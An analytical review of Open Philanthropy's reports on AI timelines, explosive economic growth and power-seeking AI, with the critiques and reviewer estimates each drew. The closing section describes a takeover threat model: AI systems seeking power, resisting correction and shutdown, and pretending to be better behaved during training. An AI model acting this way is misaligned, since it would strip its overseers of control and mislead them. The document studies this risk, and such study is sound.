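Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it did as well as AlexNet, the best of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra knew of one other systematic study, by Katja Grace in 2013, which covered six areas of computing. She did not examine it in detail because Grace had written most of it before the deep learning boom. Instead, she relied on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought its results were consistent with halving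 times of 13 to 36 months.

She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, so large groups of researchers can work on it directly. Nobody can do that for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, and such a model might also need progress on several separate problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. The adjustment went in the wrong direction, although the reasoning was sensible. Alexander explains that later research found algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. By 2019, matching AlexNet was one of those easy tasks, unlike building the most capable AI in the world.

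Later data showed how far off she was. In 2025 John Crox checked a later version of the model, by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, against Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 and its projections from AI companies' plans. Most of his corrections apply to Cotra's version too. According to Alexander, both forecasters came close on spending and hardware prices, but they didn't account for companies running their training for longer. They also expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7.

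Alexander describes the distance to transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor. At a constant growth factor g, closing it takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years. Changing one input at a time shows where the error came from:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasters' figures | 3.6 | 22 |
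| The same, with Hernandez and Brown's rate left as it was | 4.7 | 18 |
| The same, with algorithms improving threefold a year | 8.3 | 13 |
| All of Epoch AI's figures | 10.7 | 12 |

So algorithmic progress accounts for about nine of the ten years. About four of those come from Cotra's decision to use a slower rate than the published one, and the other five come from the published rate.

Constant growth is a simplification, because spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Cotra assumed growth would slow. Her doubling times combine to a growth factor of only about 2.5 a year after 2025, as in the rough calculation above, and at that rate the same gap would take 31 years to close. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model, it gave 2030.

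Cotra's caveats helped readers see which of her numbers were uncertain, but not which of those were wrong, so they didn't single out the inputs she should have studied more. She was as frank about neglecting hardware prices as she was about the inputs she got wrong. She wrote that semiconductor professionals regularly produce detailed forecasts of hardware prices, and that she had neither read any nor interviewed a single hardware expert. Her hardware price forecast still turned out fine.

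A reader who experimented with the model could easily miss it too. When Alexander tried in 2022, he used Hernandez and Brown's faster rate of algorithmic progress, but he also made hardware prices fall more slowly, cut maximum spending to a tenth, lowered economic growth and changed the weights on the anchors. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that his changes didn't do much. He had changed the most important input in the right direction, but his other changes hid the effect.

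### The argument over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought no choice of inputs could fix the forecast. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue that opens with Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. He expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations per second by then, which was his estimate of the brain's computing power. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive.

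Yudkowsky argues that predicting when AI will arrive requires knowing three things: how much computing power is available, how fast people learn about intelligence and algorithms, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and "we know almost nothing" about the third.

Yudkowsky also argued that the brain is a bad yardstick. It uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for the computing it does. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so it must do an enormous number of things in parallel, whereas a chip can perform a billion steps in sequence. Someone who really understood intelligence could therefore build it with much less computation than a brain uses. Yudkowsky was reluctant to offer his own date, but he said Cotra's was too late. If the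 existing approach was going to take until the 2050s, he expected people to find a better one first.

Yudkowsky deserves some credit, because the input that turned out to be wrong belongs to his second factor. But he expected a breakthrough that would make the whole calculation irrelevant. Instead there was steady improvement, which Epoch AI could measure and Crox could put straight into the model.

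The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected more specifically that Cotra's model essentially rested on the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does, he argued, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution, and most of the report's complexity adds nothing. He also noted in passing that little work had gone into the forecast of algorithmic progress, which rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about hardware but right about the broader point that a model that looks complicated can depend on one or two numbers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a similar complaint, that Cotra spent most of her time on the anchors and relatively little on algorithms, prices and spending.

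Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms but said they missed the report's purpose. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he described it as a tool for informing a judgement about timelines. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* explains the idea at more length. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature and gives a best guess, Cotra's model leaves out obviously important influences, such as the difficulty of getting the right training data, so it can't pick out the most likely year. Karnofsky didn't expect AI to develop the way the model assumes. But on Cotra's projections, companies would be able to afford almost any training run one could imagine needing by 2060, and he thought it would be at least mildly surprising if nobody had succeeded by then.

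He turned this into probabilities and indicated how far he thought a reasonable person could disagree. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and he didn't have "a lot of sympathy" for anyone who went above 50%. He put the chance at 50% by 2060, though he could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%, and at two in three by 2100.

This is a good defence of the report against the charge of false precision, but it doesn't justify the forecast. The corrected model has a median of 2030, so it gives AI more than a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. The report was therefore also misleading about what one could reasonably believe. It made AI seem too far off, which is the direction of error that matters most to a foundation deciding how fast to spend.

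Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She attributed most of the change to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", and much less to events. That made some readers suspicious. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion below Alexander's 2026 article, one reader suggested that social pressure might have determined her 2020 forecast. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded respectable again. Her revision also followed the change in opinion around her.

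The reply was that Cotra had little room to adjust anything, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed. That isn't quite right, since she had also named Grace's study. The suspicious reader also pointed out that her 2022 revision made about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she had other ways to reach an earlier date.

Still, some evidence counts against motivated reasoning. Cotra said in February 2021 that the foundation was working on projects that might convince it of much shorter timelines than hers, which would be odd if it were avoiding such timelines. And $1 billion for a single training run did not sound respectable in 2020. Motivated reasoning is almost impossible to rule out, but the simpler explanation is that she used the evidence she had and made a reasonable adjustment that turned out badly.

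Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, which asked how the report had affected the foundation's grants. He wrote that long timelines and low estimates of the danger had been "in control of funding". He recalled people at the foundation telling him that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, should expect decisions based on roughly those views. He invited insiders to prove him wrong.

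One person with some inside knowledge of the foundation agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly described its view around 2020. But this person didn't think it had made much difference to grants for technical research, because people usually prefer to act on the possibility that AI will come soon, when they have more chance of affecting the outcome. The same person thought Cotra's approach was a bad way to predict timelines, but better than any other, and acknowledged that part of it has little support. Getting from a brain to a machine requires assuming that human technology falls short of nature by about the same margin in different fields, and the evidence for that was an eight-page document.

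In February 2026, Alexander judged that Cotra had been right about nearly everything difficult. Progress came from giant data centres, people could measure it in effective compute, and no new paradigm made the calculation obsolete. Correcting one number would have brought her date very close to what people now expect, which he finds encouraging for forecasting in general. But her date was still wrong, and he concludes that one bad estimate can ruin a project that gets almost everything else right. He also thinks she should have been less certain. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the one that now looks most likely, in part because it used fixed growth rates when it should have used ranges.

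A rebuttal soon appeared on the forum LessWrong, under the label "report-based epistemology". Its writer argued that rough estimates work well when every step is nearly right. If somebody multiplies five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. That's good enough for comparing malaria nets with deworming. But if one step has no connection to reality, the answer has none either, even if the other steps are careful. Averaging several anchors helps only if the person choosing them has some idea of what a sensible anchor looks like, and the writer argued that a serious estimate of the computation done by nematodes showed that Cotra had no such idea.

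The writer also disputed the claim that there had been no new paradigm. From 2024, AI companies got large improvements by letting models reason for longer before answering, which the biological anchors forecast didn't include. Alexander had considered this and judged the effect too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

One commenter retold a joke about a retired engineer who fixes a machine by making a chalk mark, then charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter wrote that commissioning a 169-page report is the $5 part, and that any bureaucracy can find a sincere person whose report will reach a conclusion that won't shock it.

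The joke fairly describes how readers can mistake length for knowledge, but the report's length isn't what made it wrong. Because everything was written down, Crox could find the bad number, replace it and get a new date, which nobody can do with another person's intuition.

The rebuttal is stronger on the anchors. Nobody will know how much computation transformative AI requires until somebody builds it. Years earlier, some of Cotra's readers had reached a median of around 2030 by keeping her growth rates and assuming a much lower computation requirement. Both corrections give the same date, so the model can match people's expectations now even if the anchors were wrong.

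### Would a specialist have got it right?

Cotra had a computer science degree but wasn't a machine learning researcher. The forecasts that specialists made at the time don't support blaming her error on this. Before she wrote her report, Grace and her colleagues had surveyed 352 AI experts, whose median date for AI that could outperform humans at every task was 2062, though the answers depended heavily on the question's wording. Cotra also had help from a specialist, Christiano, who had a doctorate in computer science and had worked at OpenAI. He summarised Grace's study of algorithms for Cotra.

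Superforecasters did worse than Cotra on the inputs, even though they had two more years of evidence, including the success of GPT-3. A forecasting tournament on existential risks asked them about several of the same quantities in the summer of 2022. According to one of the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, they predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. OpenAI spent roughly $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022. With the tournament's figures for hardware, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model would have given a median of about 2090, forty years later than her own.

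The people who came closer had mostly thought hard about her model. Daniel Kokotajlo, another generalist who later worked on the forecast AI 2027, told her in the February 2021 discussion that his median was about 2032. He disagreed with her mainly about horizons. People with shorter timelines tended to believe that a scaled-up GPT-3 might be transformative even if it had learned only from quick feedback. Guille Costa, an intern at the foundation, had made a version of the model that explicitly included this possibility, and it gave a median of 2040 with Cotra's other assumptions unchanged.

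Another reader in that discussion, with a background in cognitive science, told her that algorithmic progress seemed to be the assumption the forecast depended on most. Cotra replied that she had extended the past trend using her two sources, and asked whether the reader's reasons for expecting faster progress were already part of that trend. When someone else asked what she would have got wrong if transformative AI arrived as early as 2025, she named the horizon and the size of the model.

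Specialists eventually produced better evidence. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving every nine months, nearly twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown had found. That is about a 2.5-fold improvement each year, still short of the threefold improvement in Epoch AI's later figures. Using the 2022 estimate in the simple calculation above would have cut 22 years to 14 and removed most of the error. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also judged that year that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

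So a specialist asked for an opinion in 2020 would probably have been no more accurate than Cotra. One who spent several months measuring algorithmic progress might well have been more accurate, and that work would have been a better use of the time than developing another anchor.

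## The explosive growth report: a non-economist reviewed by economists

Cotra's forecast could be checked against economics without debating its assumptions about brains. Her median of 2050 implied about an even chance that by then AI could make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. It has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. If economists have strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100, her forecast must be wrong. Holden Karnofsky prompted Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, to find out whether they do.

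Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output could be growing by more than 30% a year by 2100, which he called explosive growth. In a summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, he explained that the economy would then double every two to three years, instead of every 20 to 30 as it does now. He found explosive growth "plausible but far from certain".

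Tom Davidson is not an economist. His Lawfare author profile lists a master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford and a job as a data scientist at a startup.

### Roodman's curve

Davidson recalls in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that much of his early work was on a paper by his colleague David Roodman. In that paper, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) looked for a mathematical pattern in the growth of human society over many millennia. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and its curve reaches infinity in 2047. The model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% chance that the year falls between 2034 and 2065.

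Roodman didn't believe in infinite output. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, he notes that the infinities disappear if the model also explains what happens to natural resources, and that an explosion can then lead to a collapse. In the post that Open Philanthropy published, he concluded that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable.

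The curve also fits recent growth badly. Its median prediction for 2020 was 7%, more than twice the true rate. When Davidson built a variant that starts from current growth, the median date for explosive growth moved to 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. The width of that range is a good reason to study what made growth speed up instead of extrapolating.

### Why growth might accelerate again

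Davidson took his explanation from economists' models of very long-run growth. For most of history, more output meant more food and therefore more people. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. Then, from about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they got richer. More output still meant more machines, but no longer more workers and researchers, and growth in income per person settled at about 2% a year. Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Labour had stopped being accumulable, but AI that can replace workers would make it so again.

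Suppose two economies each produce 100 and start out growing at about 2% a year. One continues at that rate. The other spends part of its extra output on AI workers and researchers, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its output. After t years it produces

100 / (1 − t/48)

| Year | Steady economy: output | Growth | Accelerating economy: output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2% | 100 | 2% |
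| 24 | 165 | 2% | 200 | 4% |
| 36 | 212 | 2% | 400 | 8% |
| 42 | 240 | 2% | 800 | 17% |
| 45 | 255 | 2% | 1,600 | 33% |

The two are hard to tell apart for a generation. In year 48 the formula divides by zero, and some people think a model that implies infinite output can't be trusted at all. Davidson replies that most models work only within some range, and that an economy would run into physical limits long before that point.

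The example also assumes that new ideas never get harder to find. To see what happens when they do, take a production function like the ones in Davidson's appendix:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.5 × W^0.1

Here Y is output, A technology, K machines, L workers and W land. Davidson used a pessimistic estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on 80 years of American data. On that estimate, each time technology doubles, keeping it improving at the same rate takes nearly nine times (2^3.1) as much research. Research must therefore grow 3.1 times as fast as technology to keep growth steady. If research is a fixed share of output, growth accelerates only if output grows more than 3.1 times as fast as technology.

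At present, machines are the only input that can be accumulated. They grow in line with output, so with a constant workforce, output grows 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times as fast as technology. That multiple is too small to sustain growth unless the population keeps rising. If AI means workers can be accumulated too, the multiple rises to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, and growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find and the supply of land is fixed.

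The report is strongest where it derives both steady and explosive growth from the same equation. The only difference is whether output can be used to increase the supply of labour.

### Objections and replies

The economy contains many different tasks, but the equation treats it as one big factory. In a 2017 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Chad Jones argued that growth depends on whichever essential tasks are hardest to improve. In Davidson's example, if machines make bread and cheese instantly but a person still has to assemble the sandwiches, sandwiches get made only as fast as that person works. The same thing happened with farming, which became so productive that it is now only a small share of rich economies.

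Davidson accepts that one task nobody can automate would eventually hold growth back. But he thinks AI might learn to do every task, or firms might reorganise their work to avoid the ones it can't do. Even if people insist on human carers, the rest of the economy could grow explosively for some time before care took up most spending. He also doubts that countries would let their spending on military technology fall towards zero just because it had become cheap.

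The objection that ideas are getting harder to find has a stronger version. Aghion and his co-authors considered an economy in which AI does all the research but people still make all the goods. In that economy, extra output can't buy more labour for production, and if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, growth slows despite the automated researchers. Davidson's best reply is that working out how to automate a task is itself research, so automated researchers would probably automate production as well.

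The historical data are also doubtful, because figures for world output as far back as 5000 BCE are estimates, not measurements. Ben Garfinkel, one of the report's reviewers, proposed that the growth rate rose in one slow step between about 1500 and 1900, rather than accelerating over millennia. Davidson points out that the forecast barely depends on the exact figures. When Roodman moved his data points to the tops and bottoms of their uncertainty ranges, the median date changed by less than five years. When Davidson discarded all data from before 1300, the model still put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 50%.

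This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Davidson acknowledges, such a model will predict an eventual explosion from any data in which growth rises on average. He also concedes that the bad data weaken the case for believing the model.

He also had to explain why economists' own forecasts were so much lower. A 2018 survey asked experts to forecast growth up to 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1% a year per person. None of them gave a 10% or higher chance to average growth above 6%. Davidson replied that the experts had rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10, and that the survey had shown them growth data from 1900 onwards and had not mentioned advanced AI. Both points are fair, though they show only that the survey was a poor test of his idea. He listed the experts' reasons for disagreeing as a subject for further research.

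Davidson conceded more on timing. The economist William Nordhaus had devised seven tests to look in American data for signs of an approaching growth explosion, such as a rising share of income going to capital. Five came out negative, and extrapolating the other two put the explosion around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that it would come before 2040.

### Where the 30% came from

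Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. He gave a 45% chance that a "virtual worker", AI that can do anything a top human employee could do remotely, would arrive by 2080. He was 80% confident that AI able to replace workers would tend to cause explosive growth, as the models imply, and he gave a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. Together these give a 60% chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives (0.8 × 0.75) and a 27% chance overall (0.45 × 0.6). A small chance of explosive growth without such AI brings the total to roughly 30%. He wrote that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60%, and he was confident only that the figure should be above 10%.

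The 45% came mainly from Cotra's framework, which Davidson gave 70% of the weight, although he leaned towards the later end of her estimates. His argument that economics doesn't rule out her forecast doesn't depend on the 45%, but the 30% doesn't independently confirm her date.

The 25% for bottlenecks has even less support. "I have done very little research on this question," he wrote. Cotra had said much the same about algorithmic progress, the input that made her forecast wrong. The economists who reviewed the report cared most about bottlenecks.

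### What the economists thought

The foundation published eight reviews with the reviewers' permission. Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner read the final version. Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell and Garfinkel commented on earlier drafts. Most of them were economists. Jones had helped write the 2017 paper on bottlenecks, which made him one of Davidson's main opponents.

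Of the reviewers, Vollrath disagreed most with Davidson. The foundation asked him how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace humans in all tasks, a case in which Davidson put the probability at 60%. Vollrath answered that it was very low, "Like 0% low". He gave explosive growth in productivity, meaning output per unit of input, perhaps a 20% chance, but he didn't think output would grow explosively too, because he expected people to work less. He argued that if wages rose by 10% a year, a worker who started at 21 could retire by 35, and others would work 15 hours a week or take every other year off.

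Vollrath's other reason was demand. As refrigerators become cheaper, he argued, people spend the money they save on things like holidays and surgery rather than on more refrigerators, so spending shifts towards industries where productivity improves slowly. He also expected some people to pay extra for things because they were inefficient to make, and he gave dinner with his wife as an example of something he didn't want to speed up.

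Davidson replied that shorter working hours wouldn't matter if robots did the work. Vollrath agreed that this would probably be true eventually, but asked how many robot servants one family could use. Davidson suggested that people might still want enormous numbers of robots to do medical research, and Vollrath accepted that demand for better health may have no limit. He also allowed that productivity might not reach its ceiling until it was 100 or 1,000 times today's level, which would take about 18 or 26 years at 30% growth a year. Vollrath expected it to take decades or centuries, but a ceiling that high would still allow a period of explosive growth, so 0% is hard to defend.

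Jones declined to give a number but thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth had risen tenfold before, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise was possible. Jones objected that the ratio depends on the starting point. If early growth was 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite. In his view, history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this made him less inclined to rely on the argument, though he noted that a sceptic in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%.

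Most of Jones's review was about bottlenecks. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but corn is now so cheap that such productivity hardly affects GDP. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of these cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, and pilots and doctors would lobby against their replacements.

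Jones calculated that if AI took over half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold increase, using what he understood to be a standard value for how well the output of one task can substitute for another's. But a fourfold increase is only about five years of growth at 30%, and Davidson counted only spells of more than ten years when he set his probabilities. On his assumption about substitution, AI would have to become infinitely productive at nearly three quarters of all tasks to produce ten years of such growth.

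Davidson also suggested an easier route to enormous growth. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about a hundred times the world average, so AI could raise output a hundredfold just by giving everyone the same. Jones replied that this was a separate argument from a different part of economics. The technology already exists elsewhere, so a lack of it isn't why poor countries fail to grow. Economists usually blame weak property rights, corruption and conflict, and Davidson hadn't explained how AI would fix those. Davidson answered that AI could at least make up for a shortage of skilled workers. Jones clearly had the better argument here, because Davidson had moved into development economics without noticing.

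But Jones also softened his objection slightly, saying that if Davidson meant a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, "then things seem more plausible". That was close to the minimum Davidson had in mind, so part of the disagreement was about how long such growth would last.

Gaggl spent about seven hours on his review. In *Comments from reviewer*, he agreed that explosive growth was possible and asked how long anyone would want it to continue. Bill Gates's wealth had recently grown by about $4 billion in a year, and Gaggl took that as a rough upper limit on what one person could consume. The average person in the world would reach that limit in 46 years at 30% growth and in 600 to 800 years at 2%. He found a few decades of explosive growth conceivable, but saw less point in it after that.

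In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek argued that GDP could miss much of the growth in an AI economy, because it counts what people consume and invest in, while much of what an AI system uses, such as energy, counts only as an intermediate input. He imagined two islands that trade with each other, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs. The AIs' economy might double every year while the humans, who buy only a few AI services and pay more and more for energy, recorded modest growth. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios. If he's right, the transformation Open Philanthropy was worried about could happen without showing up in the statistic Davidson used.

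Korinek also warned that a formula can fit the past and still be useless for predicting the future. Someone who extrapolated the growth in animal size up to the dinosaurs would have predicted creatures tall enough to touch the moon. Vollrath made the same point using his daughter's weight, which tripled in her first year and at that rate would have reached 2.7 billion pounds by age 18.

The reviews mainly changed how Davidson presented his case. Korinek had told him to ask more generally which inputs can be accumulated, instead of focusing on labour, and Davidson rewrote the argument that way. He also made it clearer that all growth models may leave out something important. Vollrath thought the report read as though explosive growth were the default, so Davidson edited the abstract. He kept world output as his measure, but told Jones that he wanted to separate human GDP from AI GDP in future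 work.

None of these four economists found an error in Davidson's algebra, and in one place he went deeper into the theory than a summary of the literature required. He noticed that models of steady growth usually work only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and that the slightest change makes growth explode or die out. The economist Pietro Peretto had published a model in 2020 that seemed to avoid this. Davidson suspected that it still depended on how firms' fixed costs rise as technology improves, and wrote to him. Peretto confirmed that steady growth would disappear if fixed costs rose with the 0.9th power of technology rather than in proportion to it. Nobody had worked through the full proof, and Vollrath thought the argument about exact parameter values applied mostly to older models that economists no longer rely on.

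The economists' corrections were about factors the equations leave out, such as what people want to buy, who would block a new technology and why poor countries stay poor. Economists develop an intuition for these factors over years of work on particular economies, and that intuition is hard to get from reading growth models, however carefully.

### Economists since 2021

Economists were already studying the question when Davidson took it up. He used a draft of Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models, and both of them commented on his report. Their review supports his central claim that growth accelerates if machines can replace all workers and technology keeps improving. It also supports his caution about fixed resources, since growth in their version with limited natural resources is 27% a year, just below his threshold for explosive growth.

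Korinek has since helped write the 2026 scenarios for growth up to 2030. The most extreme scenario has growth of 15% a year, which is half the rate Davidson called explosive but a decade earlier than the date at which he began to take explosive growth seriously. Much of the gap between that scenario and the mildest one depends on how many tasks AI can do and how quickly firms adopt it, the same questions on which the argument about bottlenecks ended in 2021.

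Outside the universities, Epoch AI built its own growth model, which can produce growth of 30% a year, according to *On Not Feeling the AGI*.

The mechanism has held up well among specialists, but economists have neither adopted Davidson's 30% probability nor replaced it with a better estimate. They have mostly published scenarios without probabilities, which is easier to defend in a journal but less useful to a funder.

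### From growth to AI research

For his next large report, Davidson moved from economics into machine learning. As Open Philanthropy describes it, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is about how long it would take to get from AI that can easily take over a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can take over all of it.

His answer relies on the same kind of feedback loop, but inside a single industry. AI that can do some of the work of AI researchers helps them find better algorithms and design better chips. These increase effective compute, so companies can train more capable AI, which takes over more of the research.

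The growth report already contained the reason to expect this loop to be strong. Across the whole economy, each doubling of technology multiplies the research needed for further progress by nearly nine. For machine learning software, Davidson cited data suggesting that each doubling raises it by only about 11%. If AI does the research, better software could easily supply that much extra effort. AI research could then accelerate even if tasks that machines can't do still held back the rest of the economy.

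The loop also avoids some of Jones's objections. In an interview in *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*, Davidson told Pethokoukis that such progress doesn't require anyone to build more chips or factories, or to do "anything at all in the physical world". Software improvements don't require new airports or put pilots out of work. Jones's point about experiments still applies because researchers have to train a model to test an idea, but that is much quicker than waiting for a new particle collider.

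The forecasts also became more dramatic. 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, a podcast episode about his models, opens with the prediction that within 15 years there will probably be a single year in which AI capabilities improve a thousandfold. The model used Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was too low, and correcting that estimate makes the predicted dates earlier. Davidson has continued to study this feedback loop at Forethought.

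## The power-seeking AI report: a philosopher puts numbers on a catastrophe

Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive, and Tom Davidson asked how fast the economy might grow once it did. As part of the same programme of worldview investigations, Joe Carlsmith asked how likely transformative AI was to end in disaster. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems would permanently take power from humans by 2070, with catastrophic results. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

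The subject suited Carlsmith, a philosopher, better than his earlier report on the brain's computing power had, because much of the work was defining terms and working out which steps the argument needs. But the probabilities also depend on machine learning, business incentives and international politics, and he wasn't a specialist in any of those.

### The six premises

More money, influence or computing power would help with almost any goal, and an AI that has been switched off can't pursue its goal. An AI that plans ahead therefore has a reason to gain and keep power, whatever its goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. If the AI's goals differ from what its makers intended, it also has a reason to resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

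He limited the argument to AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over humans. He then set out six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
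|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
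| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the first number largely from other people's work, including his colleagues' forecasts, and didn't argue for it in the report. He had the most trouble with the third. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the goals that result, and a system might pretend to be better behaved than it is. But a developer only needs the system to behave well in the situations it will meet. Carlsmith thought that ordinary testing would expose many problems, and that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

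The damage in premise 4 equals that of about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, but he was pessimistic about international coordination and thought the less responsible developers would go ahead anyway. Even after a disaster on that scale, he gave humanity a better than even chance of regaining control. He admitted he hadn't thought very much about the last premise.

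Because the probabilities are multiplied together, changing one changes the total in proportion. Replacing only the 40% for premise 3 with 15%, as one reviewer did, lowers the total from 5.1% to 1.9%. Replacing it with 75%, which two others chose, raises the total to 9.6%. Changing a single premise can lower the total by a larger factor than it can raise it, since certainty about one premise would bring the total to 13% at most, while enough doubt about one could bring it close to zero.

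Carlsmith didn't break down his later increase by premise. Complete certainty that the technology would arrive by 2070 would have raised his estimate to only 8%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about something else as well.

He acknowledged that the estimate was unstable. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. He also suspected that his social circle influenced his judgment, because the people he discussed the subject with most were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

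### Twelve public reviews

Machine learning researchers such as Jared Kaplan and Jacob Steinhardt commented on the work before Carlsmith released his draft in April 2021. Open Philanthropy then sent the draft to outside reviewers with a list of questions. Aschenbrenner (2021) filled in the form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which allowed short answers. Carlsmith would see the answers by default, but reviewers could send the foundation private remarks separately.

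Twelve reviews are public, several with Carlsmith's replies. An academic economist who works on AI wrote another but declined to publish it. In one of the most detailed exchanges, Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* called the report "remarkably well-reasoned and thorough" but its conclusion much too optimistic.

| Reviewer | Background | Catastrophe by 2070 | Main objection |
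|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time | Over 77% | Society will respond so badly that alignment needn't be very hard for it to fail |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Generalist who forecasts AI | 65% | AI will probably come around 2030, and there may be no useful warnings |
| Eli Lifland | Competitive forecaster | 30% | The report is about avoiding disaster when it should be about reaching safety |
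| Neel Nanda | AI safety researcher | 9% | Developers' decisions are less rational than Carlsmith assumes |
| David Wallace | Philosopher of physics | 2% | Building such systems may require understanding their goals |
| Anonymous | Software engineer on an AI research team | 2% | People will learn from early failures |
| Ben Garfinkel | Generalist in AI governance | 0.4% | Training could plausibly select against power-seeking |
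| Anonymous | Academic computer scientist | Below 0.001% | The report neglects links between human misuse of AI and misaligned AI |
| David Thorstad | Philosopher | 0.00002% | The report needs a positive argument that AI would seek power |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. (The computer scientist may have misunderstood the last premise, so that figure is less reliable than the others.)

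Wallace and the software engineer both ended up at 2%, but they disagreed sharply about the premises. Wallace gave premise 1, which concerned the technology, only 10%, but he was 95% sure that misaligned systems would do great damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave 90% for the technology and 10% for the damage. If the foundation had asked only for a final probability, the two would have appeared to agree.

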